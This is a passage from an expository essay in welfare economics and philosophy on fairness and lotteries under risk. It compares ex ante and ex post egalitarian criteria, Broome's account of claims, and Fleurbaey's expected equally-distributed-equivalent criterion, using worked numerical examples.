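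Suppose the prize is worth 4 to Ann and 8 to Bob, and a person behind the veil is equally likely to be either. A fair coin maximizes the Nash product and gives expected utilities of 2 and 4. Dividing Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 4 makes the prize worth 2 to each of them. The egalitarian then accepts only the fair coin. The utilitarian has no objection to it but is indifferent between all lotteries for the prize, including giving it to Ann outright.

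Garrabrant originally made a stronger claim about uniqueness but corrected it after a question from Caspar Oesterheld. If the egalitarian only cares about raising the lowest expected utility, different choices of units can lead to different agreed outcomes. The outcome is unique if the egalitarian also requires everyone to have the same expected utility.

The argument is most useful when nobody knows how to compare different people's units of utility. But if Bob really would gain twice as much as Ann, rescaling the prize to the same size for both discards relevant information. Garrabrant suggests that fairness might favour Nash bargaining even when comparisons are possible, but this needs a separate argument, since his proof relies on being free to choose the units.

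### Planners who must randomize

A recent theorem supports randomization without using a concave function. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, study how often a planner should choose each option, given how often each member of society would. They assume that individual choices are somewhat random. Their version of the Pareto principle says that if everyone's choice probabilities satisfy the same linear condition, the planner's must satisfy it too. For example, if everyone is at least twice as likely to choose A as B, the planner must be as well.

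In one of their examples, 90% of one population and 30% of another favour policy *a* over policy *b*. Each person gains 1 from *a* if they favour it and loses 1 if they don't. A utilitarian who gives the populations equal weight always chooses *a*. But both populations choose *b* at least 10% of the time, so the utilitarian violates the condition. Averaging the two populations' choices would give *a* 60% of the time.

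Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that a planner satisfies their condition exactly when she acts as if she drew a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and let that person choose. A planner who never randomizes therefore violates it. In Diamond's example, drawing Ann or Bob with equal probability gives each an even chance of the prize.

The theorem supports Diamond less than this suggests. A planner who always copies Ann also satisfies the condition, and randomizes only as much as Ann does. Bob gets a fair chance because the rule gives him equal weight, which the theorem does not require. The rule can also violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose a compromise would give Ann and Bob 3 each. If whoever is drawn takes the whole prize of 4, each expects only 2, so both would be better off with the compromise. Any rule that sums a concave function of expected utilities selects the compromise.

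### A change that is certain to make things worse

The most serious objection to ex ante egalitarianism is that it conflicts with statewise dominance in the case of the safe share. An ex ante egalitarian cannot avoid the conflict by objecting only to unequal expected utilities, because when nothing is uncertain, people's expected utilities are their final utilities. The square-root measure therefore ranks both (4, 0) for certain and (0, 4) for certain below the safe share, yet it ranks the toss above the safe share, even though the toss must end in one of those two outcomes.

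As before, a milder aversion to inequality only requires a larger safe share. With λ at ½ in Epstein and Segal's rule, a safe share of 1.7 each scores 8.67, more than either result of the toss, which scores 8, but less than the toss itself, which scores 12.

To see how serious this is in Fleurbaey's climate example, suppose two equally large regions now have a utility of 2 per person. Climate change will raise one region to 4 and reduce the other to 0, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Everyone still expects 2, so an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless. If the winning region would get 4.2 instead, everyone would expect 2.1, the square-root score would rise from 2.83 to 2.90, and the ex ante egalitarian would consider the change an improvement. But one region is certain to end up with 4.2 and the other with 0, and that distribution scores only 2.05.

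A government that followed this criterion would spend nothing to prevent the change. If scientists then worked out which region would lose, the government would regard the change as a disaster, although it had already known that one region would be ruined. Fleurbaey considers this a more serious failure of rationality than violating expected utility theory.

### Where the value of a chance lies

Defenders of ex ante egalitarianism can reply that dominance assumes what they deny, that a prospect can be evaluated by looking at each state separately. Bob's chance of winning depends on more than one state. A toss that lands heads is fair to him because he would have won on tails, and a description of the utilities in the heads state alone cannot include that fact. Following Diamond and Sen, Epstein and Segal similarly object to independence because it implies that only final states matter, and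 not the process of choice.

This is a good reply when the alternative is choosing Ann for certain. It is less convincing when the alternative is the safe share, which already treats Ann and Bob equally because they have the same expected utility and neither gets less than the other in any state. The toss is better on this view only because it raises both expectations from 1.5 to 2, so only ex ante Pareto is left to defend it. Defenders can say that a group should not impose the safe share on two people who would both rather toss the coin. But people in both regions would also accept climate change if it raised everyone's expectation to 2.1, so the same argument applies there.

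The view also implies that sharing a prize is no better than tossing a coin for it. Suppose the prize is a cake and half of it is worth 2 to either person. Cutting the cake gives (2, 2) for certain and scores 2.83, the same as the toss, yet most parents would cut it. Epstein and Segal point out that lotteries are unnecessary when goods can be divided, but their rule still doesn't favour cutting the cake over tossing for it.

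One could try to distinguish the coin toss from the climate change by saying that only a deliberate lottery gives people chances in the sense that matters for fairness. The group tosses a coin because Ann and Bob have equal claims, whereas nobody chose the uncertainty about the climate as a fair way to decide which region suffers. Someone who draws this distinction can prefer the toss to giving Ann the prize outright and still oppose the climate change. But they can no longer rank prospects by expected utilities alone, since these may be the same whether a coin or the climate determines who loses.

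## Treating unfairness as part of the outcome

Ex ante egalitarians give up independence because the utilities in a single state do not show whether Bob had a chance. John Broome would instead change the utilities to include whether he had one. In several works, including *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that Diamond's example describes the outcomes incompletely. If a hospital gives Ann the only kidney without a lottery, Bob goes without a kidney, as he would if he lost a fair lottery, but the hospital has also treated him unfairly. Broome thinks that denying Bob a fair chance harms him, so his utility should be lower when there was no lottery.

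### A cost for being passed over

Let k be the size of this harm. Whoever has no chance of the prize loses k, and the example becomes:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | (4, −k) | (4, −k) | 4 − k |
| Bob for certain | (−k, 4) | (−k, 4) | 4 − k |
| Coin toss | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 |

With equal weights, the weighted sum is now higher for the toss for any positive k. Choosing the toss is also consistent with dominance, because its total is higher by k however the coin lands.

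Preferring the coin toss is now consistent with independence, because the toss is a mixture of "Ann wins after a fair toss" and "Bob wins after a fair toss", and both are better than a direct gift. Independence still implies that an even mixture of the two direct gifts, "Ann wins and Bob is passed over" and "Bob wins and Ann is passed over", is exactly as good as either of them. But the toss is not that mixture, because someone who tosses a coin passes nobody over.

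The arithmetic is the same as when a utilitarian counts Bob's resentment, but k now represents the unfairness to Bob rather than a feeling. In the case of the two unconscious patients, Bob feels no resentment, but using alphabetical order still makes the outcome worse for him by k, so the random number generator is better.

Counting unfairness as a harm of size k also handles near ties. If the prize is worth 4.01 to Ann and 4 to Bob, giving it directly to Ann yields 4.01 − k and a fair toss yields 4.005, so the toss is better whenever k is above 0.005. But k cannot be a fixed harm that occurs only when someone has no chance at all. If it were, the group could avoid it by giving Bob one chance in a thousand, which would yield 4.00999 and beat the fair toss. The harm has to grow as Bob's chance falls below Ann's, so a full description of the outcome must include the odds.

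### Claims and their strength

Putting a number on the harm does not explain why a direct gift is unfair. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome argues that utilitarianism does not adequately explain when fairness requires random selection. His own account, developed further in "Fairness" (1990), starts from claims. Someone has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them is also a duty owed to them. A doctor has a good reason to treat a surgeon who will go on to save others, but does not owe her treatment for that reason. The surgeon's need for treatment, however, may give her a claim. Claims can also come from rights or debts of gratitude.

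Broome treats fairness as purely comparative, requiring only that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that if Ann and Bob have equal claims to a kidney and the hospital throws it away, the hospital has treated them perfectly fairly. It has also acted terribly, because claims give rise to a separate requirement that they be satisfied. Fairness is one good among others, and here the benefit of saving a life outweighs it.

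A lottery is therefore second best in terms of fairness. It treats Ann and Bob equally in giving them the same chance, but unequally in giving only one of them the kidney. A direct gift treats them unequally in both respects. One can represent this by giving the loser two separate costs: m for ending up with less than someone with an equal claim, and k for having had no fair chance. Throwing the prize away then yields 0, the toss yields 4 − m and the direct gift yields 4 − m − k. The toss always beats the gift, but it beats throwing the prize away only if m is less than 4. Piller thinks that in competitive settings people may reasonably prefer waste. His example is two children who would sooner give up a Sunday outing than draw lots and see the other one's choice win. (The cost m also makes common fate better than the toss, which is where Broome's concern for final equality comes in.)

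Broome wrote that a chance of the good gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Peter Stone and Tim Henning, who have both surveyed the arguments for lotteries, took him to mean that the chance is a substitute for the good, so that a lottery shares out chances as a parent shares out cake. Piller argues that they misread him. Nothing is left over when a parent cuts a cake in half, but after a hospital has divided the chances equally, there is still a whole kidney to give to one patient. A lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, but it does not satisfy any part of Bob's claim to the kidney. The table above fits this reading, since Bob gets nothing extra for having had a chance and the toss only spares him the harm of being passed over.

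When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a lottery weighted in proportion to them. This is attractive when the difference is small, because it seems wrong for Bob to lose his whole chance if his need is only very slightly less than Ann's. Brad Hooker objects with a case where one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, the proposal seems to give the second person about one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving him none. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery here. Neglecting a very weak claim is slightly unfair, but a lottery risks neglecting a very strong one, so it is fairer to give the medicine to the person whose life is at stake. This answer is sensible, though it leaves us to judge when a lottery stops being worthwhile.

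### Can redescription save any preference?

If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no preference can violate the axioms, and Harsanyi's theorem no longer supports one way of choosing over another. Suppose a judge would give a prize to Ann over Bob, to Bob over Carol and to Carol over Ann. These preferences appear to violate transitivity, but the judge could remove the cycle by counting "Ann wins when Bob was the alternative" and "Ann wins when Carol was the alternative" as different outcomes.

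Broome replies by limiting redescription. He counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A judge who would toss a silver coin but not a copper one cannot justify this preference by including the metal in the description of the outcome, because nobody has a reason to care about the metal. The judge does have a reason to care whether Bob had a chance, because Bob has a claim. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) points out that Broome insists that redescriptions follow some independently plausible principle.

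The reply works, but it means that the independence axiom can't settle whether Diamond was right. Whether someone who prefers the toss violates independence now depends on whether unfairness is a real harm, and redescribing the outcomes doesn't establish that it is. Harsanyi could accept Broome's rule and answer that Bob is no worse off for having had no chance, in which case k is zero and the tie returns. The argument that unfairness is a harm has to come from Broome's theory of claims.

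When outcomes are redescribed this way, Harsanyi's theorem also supports less than he wanted. It still yields a weighted sum of utilities, but those utilities already include fairness. A classical utilitarian, who counts only how happy people are or how far they get what they want, could reject k altogether.

### Lotteries that nobody can hold

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group can rank every lottery over the outcomes. Once the outcomes include how Ann won, some of these lotteries are impossible. For example, one lottery would make "Ann wins after a fair toss" certain. If Ann is certain to win, it seems that Bob never had a chance and that the toss was not fair.

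This example is less damaging than it looks, because the toss may already have happened. Fleurbaey describes a case where Ann has won a lottery and someone flips the coin again without changing who gets the prize. From then on, it is certain that Ann wins after a fair toss.

The even mixture of the two direct gifts is harder to make sense of. It is supposed to result in either "Ann wins and Bob is passed over" or "Bob wins and Ann is passed over", with equal probability. But holding this lottery would give both of them a fair chance, so neither outcome could occur as described. Broome's defence of independence relies on distinguishing this mixture from the real toss. One can still ask a group to imagine the mixture and rank it, but it is hard to know what would make the ranking right.

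Broome noticed the difficulty, which arises in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory as well as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A way around it is to use the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Jeffrey assigns desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. For a fair toss,

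D(toss) = ½ D(Ann wins and there was a toss) + ½ D(Bob wins and there was a toss).

The theory allows "Ann wins and there was a toss" to differ in desirability from "Ann wins". It also doesn't require anyone to rank a toss in which the loser was passed over without a chance, because a contradictory proposition has no desirability. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem within this theory. A utilitarian who accepts redescription can therefore use the theorem without ranking impossible lotteries.

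### What would have happened on tails

In 1952 the economist Paul Samuelson defended independence on the ground that only one outcome of a lottery can occur, the point that Epstein and Segal illustrate with wine and steak. Broome found this argument appealing and thought it created a presumption in favour of independence. His redescription is in one sense consistent with Samuelson's argument, because the unfairness to Bob is part of what happens on heads. But the heads outcome is unfair only because Bob would not have won on tails either.

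Bradley and Stefánsson think that a label such as "fair" is not enough, and that a theory should show what it is about a lottery that makes its outcomes better. They extend Jeffrey's theory so that it covers counterfactuals, which are propositions about what would have happened if something else had been true. In their model, a possibility specifies the actual world and also the world that would have been actual under each of various suppositions. If the coin lands heads and Ann wins, there are two cases to compare:

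- Ann wins, and Bob would have won on tails.
- Ann wins, and she would also have won on tails.

Someone who shares Diamond's judgement prefers the former. The fairness of the toss now follows from its structure, since a toss is an arrangement under which Ann would win on heads and Bob on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that such a preference can satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms.

They also distinguish two ideas that Samuelson's argument conflates. Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. Independence, in the form they discuss, says that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. A planner can reject actualism and keep independence. Suppose she values a win by either person at 4, and adds 1 if Bob would have won on the side that did not come up, or 0.5 if Ann would have. Ann for certain is then worth 4.5, Bob for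 certain 5 and the toss 4.75. This planner cares about things that never happened, but the toss is still worth only the average of the two certain wins. Diamond's judgement also requires that Bob's unrealized win matters because Ann won, so that value depends on the combination of what happened and what would have happened.

The same approach covers the best-known counterexample to independence, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer £2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 of 100 tickets win £2,500, 66 win £2,400 and one wins nothing. Yet when all the other tickets win nothing, they prefer 33 tickets that win £2,500 to 34 that win £2,400. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences. A common explanation is that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain. Broome would include regret in the outcomes here, and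 unfairness in Diamond's case. Bradley and Stefánsson treat both as cases in which the value of what happens depends on what could have happened.

They draw a more radical conclusion than Broome, who wants to keep expected utility. They argue that rationality does not require it. In their framework, expected utility theory implies that what would happen under one supposition is probabilistically independent of what would happen under another. They give a counterexample in which a prize is in one of two boxes. Just before you open one, someone tells you that you would win if you opened the other, and you can infer that the box you are about to open is empty.

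The box example does not involve fairness, so it weakens the case for the axioms without strengthening the case for the toss. Someone who thinks it better for Bob to have had no chance could use the same model and satisfy the same axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that a full explanation would include why counterfactuals can have moral value, but they leave that question aside.

### From a label to a formula

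Fleurbaey's defence of dominance assumes that the utilities in each state contain everything relevant to judging the outcome, including how it came about. If a fair chance matters, then (4, 0) after a lottery is better than (4, 0) without one, and a table that shows the same numbers for both omits something relevant. Fleurbaey accepts that a fair chance may enter personal utility, because having had a chance of winning is a fact about Bob alone. He does not want Bob's utility to include a dislike of inequality, which depends on how Bob compares with Ann.

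On this view k is acceptable and m is not. But the distinction is less clear if Broome is right that fairness is comparative. If the hospital throws the kidney away, Bob has no chance of getting it, yet nobody has treated him unfairly. Whether his lack of a chance is a harm depends on whether Ann had a chance. Fleurbaey could say that a chance is good for Bob whatever chance Ann has, but this is closer to the view that Stone and Henning attributed to Broome than to Broome's own.

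Fleurbaey left an explicit model to later work. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) call Broome's approach elegant but too abstract to apply, because it does not say how to calculate the adjusted utilities. They let the value of an outcome depend on what people would have had in other states. One of their examples uses a weighted average of each person's final and expected utility. With equal weights, Ann's 4 and Bob's 0 become 3 and 1 after a toss that Ann wins, but stay at 4 and 0 after a gift. Adding the square roots of these adjusted utilities gives 2.73 for the toss and 2 for the gift.

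This additive rule has a problem when everyone shares the same fate. Common fate also scores 2.73, while giving Ann and Bob 1.9 each for certain scores 2.76. The rule therefore ranks the certain 1.9 higher, although both people expect 2 from common fate and neither can end up behind the other. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that any additive rule of this kind must give no weight to final inequality if it is to respect people's expected utilities whenever they all share the same fate.

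Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) give up the additive form in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, a set of workshop slides they describe as work in progress. They start from the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome and adjust it for how people's expectations compare. They propose two families of rules.

Rules in the first family multiply the equivalent by a penalty for unequal expectations. To calculate the penalty, they add 1 to each person's expectation and divide the equally distributed equivalent of the results by their average. With square roots throughout, Ann for certain has an equivalent of 1. The expectations plus 1 are 5 and 1, with an equivalent of 2.62 and an average of 3. The penalty is therefore 2.62/3, or about 0.87, and the adjusted value is about 0.87 as well. If a toss decides, the expectations are equal and there is no penalty.

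In the second family, people with worse expectations get more weight when the outcome is assessed. Suppose each person's weight is proportional to 1/(1 + E), where E is their expectation. If Ann gets the prize for certain, Bob's weight is five times hers, so his having nothing counts for much more.

The table applies both rules to the four prospects, treating the utilities as the amounts to be distributed and averaging over heads and tails.

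| Prospect | Penalty for unequal expectations | Extra weight for worse expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 |
| Safe share | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Common fate | 2 | 2 |

Both rules rank the toss above the direct gift, as Diamond wanted. They also rank the safe share above the toss, which the ex ante egalitarian rules do not. To get this ranking, they give up ex ante Pareto, which Bardier and colleagues keep only for prospects in which everyone ends up equal in every possible outcome.

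The two families differ on whether people should be compensated afterwards for having had worse prospects. Suppose Ann and Bob both end up with 2, but Bob's expectation was lower. Under the first family, dividing the 4 equally is still best. Under the second, it would be better to move a little from Ann to Bob as compensation.

Bardier and colleagues say that their fairness principles do not yet narrow the choice to a few simple rules. The choice matters because giving Ann the prize without a toss is a loss of 0.13 under one rule in the table and 0.89 under the other. These formulas at least make Broome's k explicit, but its size still depends on which functions one chooses.

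## Ex post egalitarianism: judging the final distribution

Without the adjustment for people's chances, the rules that Bardier and colleagues propose are forms of ex post egalitarianism. An ex post egalitarian judges the final distribution of utility in each state and ranks prospects by the expected value of those judgements. The name can mislead. As Adler and Sanchirico point out in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, ex post egalitarians choose at the same moment and under the same uncertainty as ex ante egalitarians. Ex ante egalitarians differ in that they average each person's utility across the states before comparing people.

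As the first section showed, this way of ranking prospects can put the safe share above a coin toss that Ann and Bob both prefer. Its defenders therefore need a reason for overriding that preference.

### What a fully informed judge would choose

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, offer a reason based on a medical case. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can produce only one of two medicines and must give it to both boys. The equal medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The risky medicine leaves one boy with excellent vision (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each boy has an even chance of either outcome. Each boy's expected utility is therefore 0.825 with the risky medicine and 0.8 with the equal one, so Teresa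 should choose the risky medicine according to ex ante Pareto.

Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she would rightly choose the equal medicine, although its total is 1.6 rather than 1.65. This choice requires quite a strong aversion to inequality. On the square-root measure, (1, 0.65) is as good as about 0.816 each, so someone using that measure would choose the unequal result. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the equal medicine gave each boy 0.82, the square-root measure would also rank it higher, and each boy would still expect more from the risky one.

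When Teresa does not know who will be lucky, she might defend the risky medicine by saying that a guardian who cared only about Bill would have recommended it, and that Adam's guardian would have agreed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that these guardians lack information. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could not justify the medicine to him by saying that his guardian, who didn't know, had thought it a good bet. She also could not justify it this way if she could easily have found out but had not bothered.

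In the actual case Teresa cannot find out, but she can work out what would happen if she did. One fully informed guardian would recommend the risky medicine and the other the equal one. Teresa would side with the boy who would do worse under the risky medicine. She would therefore choose the equal medicine whichever boy that was, so she should choose it now.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the rule behind this the Principle of Full Information. It is a slightly stronger version of statewise dominance. If full information might make you prefer one option but could never make you prefer the other, you should already prefer the first. The story of the guardians explains why someone should accept the principle even when everyone affected would rather she didn't.

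The principle does not apply to risks that people share. If both boys were sure to get the same result from the risky medicine, Teresa would, with full information, choose that medicine in one state and the equal medicine in the other. Without knowing the state, she could not infer which she would choose, so she would have no reason to depart from the boys' expected utilities. The argument therefore counts against Ann and Bob's preference for the coin toss, but not against their preference for common fate, where both get 4 or both get nothing.

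*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* makes a similar distinction by examining what the Pareto principle means. Ann and Bob each expect 2 from the coin toss, but "the loser", who is one of them, expects nothing. The article argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete. It favours a "supervaluationist" reading, on which the principle favours a prospect only if it is better for everyone under every admissible way of picking people out. If "the winner" and "the loser" are admissible, the principle does not favour the toss over the safe share. It still favours common fate, which gives everyone an expectation of 2 however one describes them.

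A utilitarian can accept the Principle of Full Information without changing her views. With full information she would choose the unequal result in both states, because its total is higher, so she chooses the risky medicine even without that information. The argument is aimed at people who already dislike inequality when they know the outcome, and it gives them a reason to act on that dislike under uncertainty too.

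If the outcome is truly a matter of chance, it is also less clear that the guardians lack information, because there is no fact yet for them to know. Fleurbaey acknowledges that someone who believes the world is indeterministic would object to calling this ignorance. He replies that most practical risks concern facts that are already settled, and that someone who knew the final state would have more information in any case. The appeal to better guardians seems weaker for a truly random device, but Teresa still knows what she will think of the result, whatever it is, and this may be all the argument needs.

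### Risks that people want to take

Adam and Bill are children, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would require Teresa to give them the risky medicine even if they were adults who asked for it. Their request would rest on incomplete information. Autonomy also gives people authority only over choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

Fleurbaey considers a related argument, that people who choose a risk should bear the consequences. How well someone ends up depends partly on the risk they chose and partly on luck, and they may be responsible for the choice but not the luck. If responsibility were a reason to ignore either, it would be a reason to ignore the expected utility they chose, which is the only thing ex ante egalitarians look at.

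Things are different when the decision-maker works for the people affected. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, judging that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet routine mammograms would have greatly helped some of the women who end up worst off, those with undetected cancer.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a doctor who acts as a patient's agent should not advise a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. But they think public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. Suppose officials could make testing less harmful by taking money from services that benefit every woman a little. They might have reason to do so even if every woman's expected utility fell slightly, because it would prevent many early deaths.

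An insurance example from Fleurbaey shows that ex ante and ex post egalitarians can reach opposite verdicts on a policy. Some people have a high risk of an accident and others a low risk, and the low-risk people are much poorer. The government can make everyone buy full insurance at a single price. This lowers the expected utility of the low-risk people, who subsidize the rest. An ex ante egalitarian rejects the policy because the low-risk people have the worst prospects. But the worst off in the final distribution are the low-risk people who have an accident, and full insurance helps them. The policy makes only the low-risk people who have no accident worse off. An ex post egalitarian with a strong enough aversion to inequality therefore supports it.

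### The expected prioritarian sum

The simplest ex post rule adds up a concave function of people's final utilities in each state, then takes the expected value of that sum. If the function is the square root, the safe share scores 2.45, while Ann for certain, the coin toss and common fate each score 2.

Adler and Sanchirico illustrate the conflict with Pareto using two people, Janet and John. One policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them at random, and the other gives 400 units to each. If both start from zero, the random policy scores 30 on the square-root measure and the equal policy scores 40, although each person's expected well-being is higher under the random policy, at 450. Adler and Sanchirico prove that any social welfare function that gives weight to equality, whether or not it is a sum, violates ex ante Pareto in some situations when applied ex post. They conclude that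 people who care about equality and judge policies only by their effects on well-being must give up the Pareto principle, as they do themselves.

The prioritarian sum violates the principle more often than a concern for equality requires. Ann and Bob both prefer common fate to the safe share, and both options always leave them equally well off, yet the safe share scores higher. Even a guaranteed 1.01 each scores slightly higher than common fate, which gives each an expected utility of 2. The result would be the same if Ann were the only person. Her utilities already reflect her attitude to risk, so taking square roots adds caution beyond her own. Fleurbaey doubts that a concern about inequality can justify this extra caution when there is no inequality.

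A prioritarian can answer that a benefit matters more if the person who gets it is badly off in absolute terms, however well off others are, so the concern is not about inequality. Raising Ann from 0 to 1.01 then matters slightly more than raising her from 1.01 to 4. This view is coherent, but it requires a benefactor who cares only about Ann to refuse gambles that are in her interest. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that when only one person's well-being is at stake, it is reasonable to maximize that person's expected utility.

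The sum is also the same for the coin toss and common fate, because Ann and Bob each have an even chance of adding 2 to the score, whether or not they win together. Broome and Fleurbaey discussed such gambles in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2015. Broome argued that they show a real difference between equality and priority, because an egalitarian must prefer the gamble in which people share the same fate, while a prioritarian must be indifferent. Fleurbaey replied that the reasons for a ranking are separate from its content, and that some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank everything the same way.

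Without risk, the sum of square roots and the equally distributed equivalent rank distributions in the same order, because one is a rescaling of the other. Under risk, the rescaling can change the ranking.

### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey's own criterion ranks prospects by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. He derives it from three axioms:

- Statewise dominance.
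- Pareto for equal risk: if two prospects both leave everyone equally well off in every state, the one that gives everyone a higher expected utility is better.
- Pareto for no risk: if two prospects involve no risk, the one that gives everyone a higher utility is better.

The proof begins by finding the equivalent of each distribution. By Pareto for no risk, 5 each is better than (4, 0), and −1 each is worse. As the equal share rises from −1 to 5, at some point it must switch from worse than (4, 0) to better. At most one equal share can be exactly as good as (4, 0), because Pareto rules out two different equal shares being equally good. With square roots, the switch happens at 1.

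Next, replace the outcome in each state with its equivalent. The coin toss becomes a prospect in which Ann and Bob both get 1 on heads and both get 1 on tails. If the ranking is continuous, the new outcomes are exactly as good as the old ones, so by dominance the new prospect is as good as the toss. (Without continuity, Fleurbaey uses equal shares slightly above and below the switching point.)

After one does the same to a rival prospect, neither of them contains any inequality. Pareto for equal risk then ranks them by the expected utility that everyone shares. If state s has probability pₛ and e(uₛ) is the equivalent of the distribution in that state, the value of a prospect is

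p₁e(u₁) + p₂e(u₂) + … + pₘe(uₘ).

The formula uses expected value because individuals rank their own prospects that way, and the group adopts their ranking whenever they all share the same fate. None of the axioms requires the group itself to rank prospects by expected value.

With square roots, the safe share is worth 1.5, compared with the 2 calculated earlier for common fate and 1 for the coin toss. The criterion therefore ranks common fate above the safe share, as Ann and Bob do. The axioms do not determine how much inequality matters. A utilitarian also satisfies them, by taking average utility as the equivalent.

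Fleurbaey's criterion still conflicts with a unanimous preference for the coin toss over the safe share. When calculated with square roots, it ranks even a certain 1.01 each above the toss, although Ann and Bob each expect nearly twice as much from the toss.

### Weighting people by rank

The criterion can respect people's expected utilities in more cases if the equivalent depends on people's ranks. For example, the worse-off person's utility could get a weight of two-thirds and the better-off person's one-third. Economists call rules of this kind generalized Gini rules. Fleurbaey proves that they are the only continuous and impartial rules that satisfy dominance and respect expected utilities whenever nobody changes places, meaning that nobody is ahead of another person in one state and behind that person in another.

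Suppose Ann has 4 for certain and Bob can choose between 1 for certain and an even chance of 2.1 or 0. Bob ends up with less than Ann whatever happens, and the gamble raises his expectation to 1.05. With square roots, the gamble lowers the expected equivalent from 2.25 to 1.99, so the group should stop him, but with the rank weights it raises the expected equivalent from 2 to 2.03.

An extreme version compares prospects by the expected utility of whoever turns out to be worst off, and uses the higher ranks only to break ties. The worst-off person may be Ann in one state and Bob in another.

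The table adds a prospect called separate coins, in which Ann and Bob each toss their own coin for a prize of 4.

| Prospect | Sum of square roots | Equivalent, square roots | Equivalent, rank weights | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Separate coins | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Common fate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe share | 2.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

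All entries are expected values. Under the three rules on the right, a prospect scores better the more closely Ann's luck matches Bob's, even though each person faces the same gamble in the coin toss, separate coins and common fate.

Fleurbaey applies this to deadly hazards. Suppose surviving has a utility of 4 and dying has a utility of 0. One hazard is certain to kill either Ann or Bob, another threatens them independently, and a third will kill both or neither. One death is expected in each case. With square roots, removing the hazard is worth 3 in the first case, 2.5 in the second and 2 in the third. The prioritarian sum and the ex ante rules give all three the same value. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is the least acceptable, but he admits that preferring an all-or-nothing hazard to independent ones is less intuitive.

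Many people have the opposite preference and would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects they are worried that it would also harm later generations. That worry does not apply in his model, because the population already includes everyone the decision affects.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, also presents an argument by Ralph Keeney that makes this preference harder to hold. Replacing one certain death with two independent risks of one-half reduces the chance of exactly one death from 1 to ½, and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths to ¼ each. Replacing the independent risks with an all-or-nothing hazard changes the probabilities by the same amounts again. Anyone who ranks hazards by an expected value that depends only on the number of deaths must approve of both changes or neither. If they think it better for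 Ann and Bob to face independent risks than for one of them to be certain to die, they must think it better still for the two to live or die together.

### Robinson, Friday and the dead

These rules are sensitive to whether people's fortunes are correlated, so the value they assign to one person's risk can depend on someone the risk does not affect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island.

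Suppose Robinson and Friday each have a utility of 2, and climbing a tree would give Robinson an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1. Climbing would raise Robinson's expected utility to 2.1, but it would lower the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off from 2 to 1.05, so the rule would forbid it. If Friday had 5 instead, Robinson would be worse off than Friday whatever happened, and the rule would let him climb. Whether Robinson should climb therefore depends on how well off Friday is, even though the climb doesn't affect Friday.

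Anyone who prefers common fate to the coin toss must accept some dependence of this kind. Suppose Bob wins on tails. Then it is better for Ann to win on tails than on heads, because they will end up equal. If Bob's prospect were irrelevant, winning on tails would still be better for Ann when Bob wins on heads, so the toss would be better than common fate. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore accept that the group must take account of people who bear risks, even if their prospects are the same in both options. Friday bears no risk, so this reason for counting him does not apply.

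In real life, only the dead are certain to face no more risk. If they count as part of the population, a government would have to know how well off people were in the distant past before deciding on a risky policy. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed in 1995 that decisions should be independent of the utilities of the dead.

A government could leave the dead out, but then its judgements would change as people died. Suppose the present generation has 2 for certain, and a later generation will have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1. Counting both generations, the square-root version of Fleurbaey's criterion gives 2 for the safe option and 1.85 for the risky one, so the government should plan for the safe option. Once the present generation has died and no longer counts, the risky option is worth 2.1 and the government should switch to it, even though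 nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

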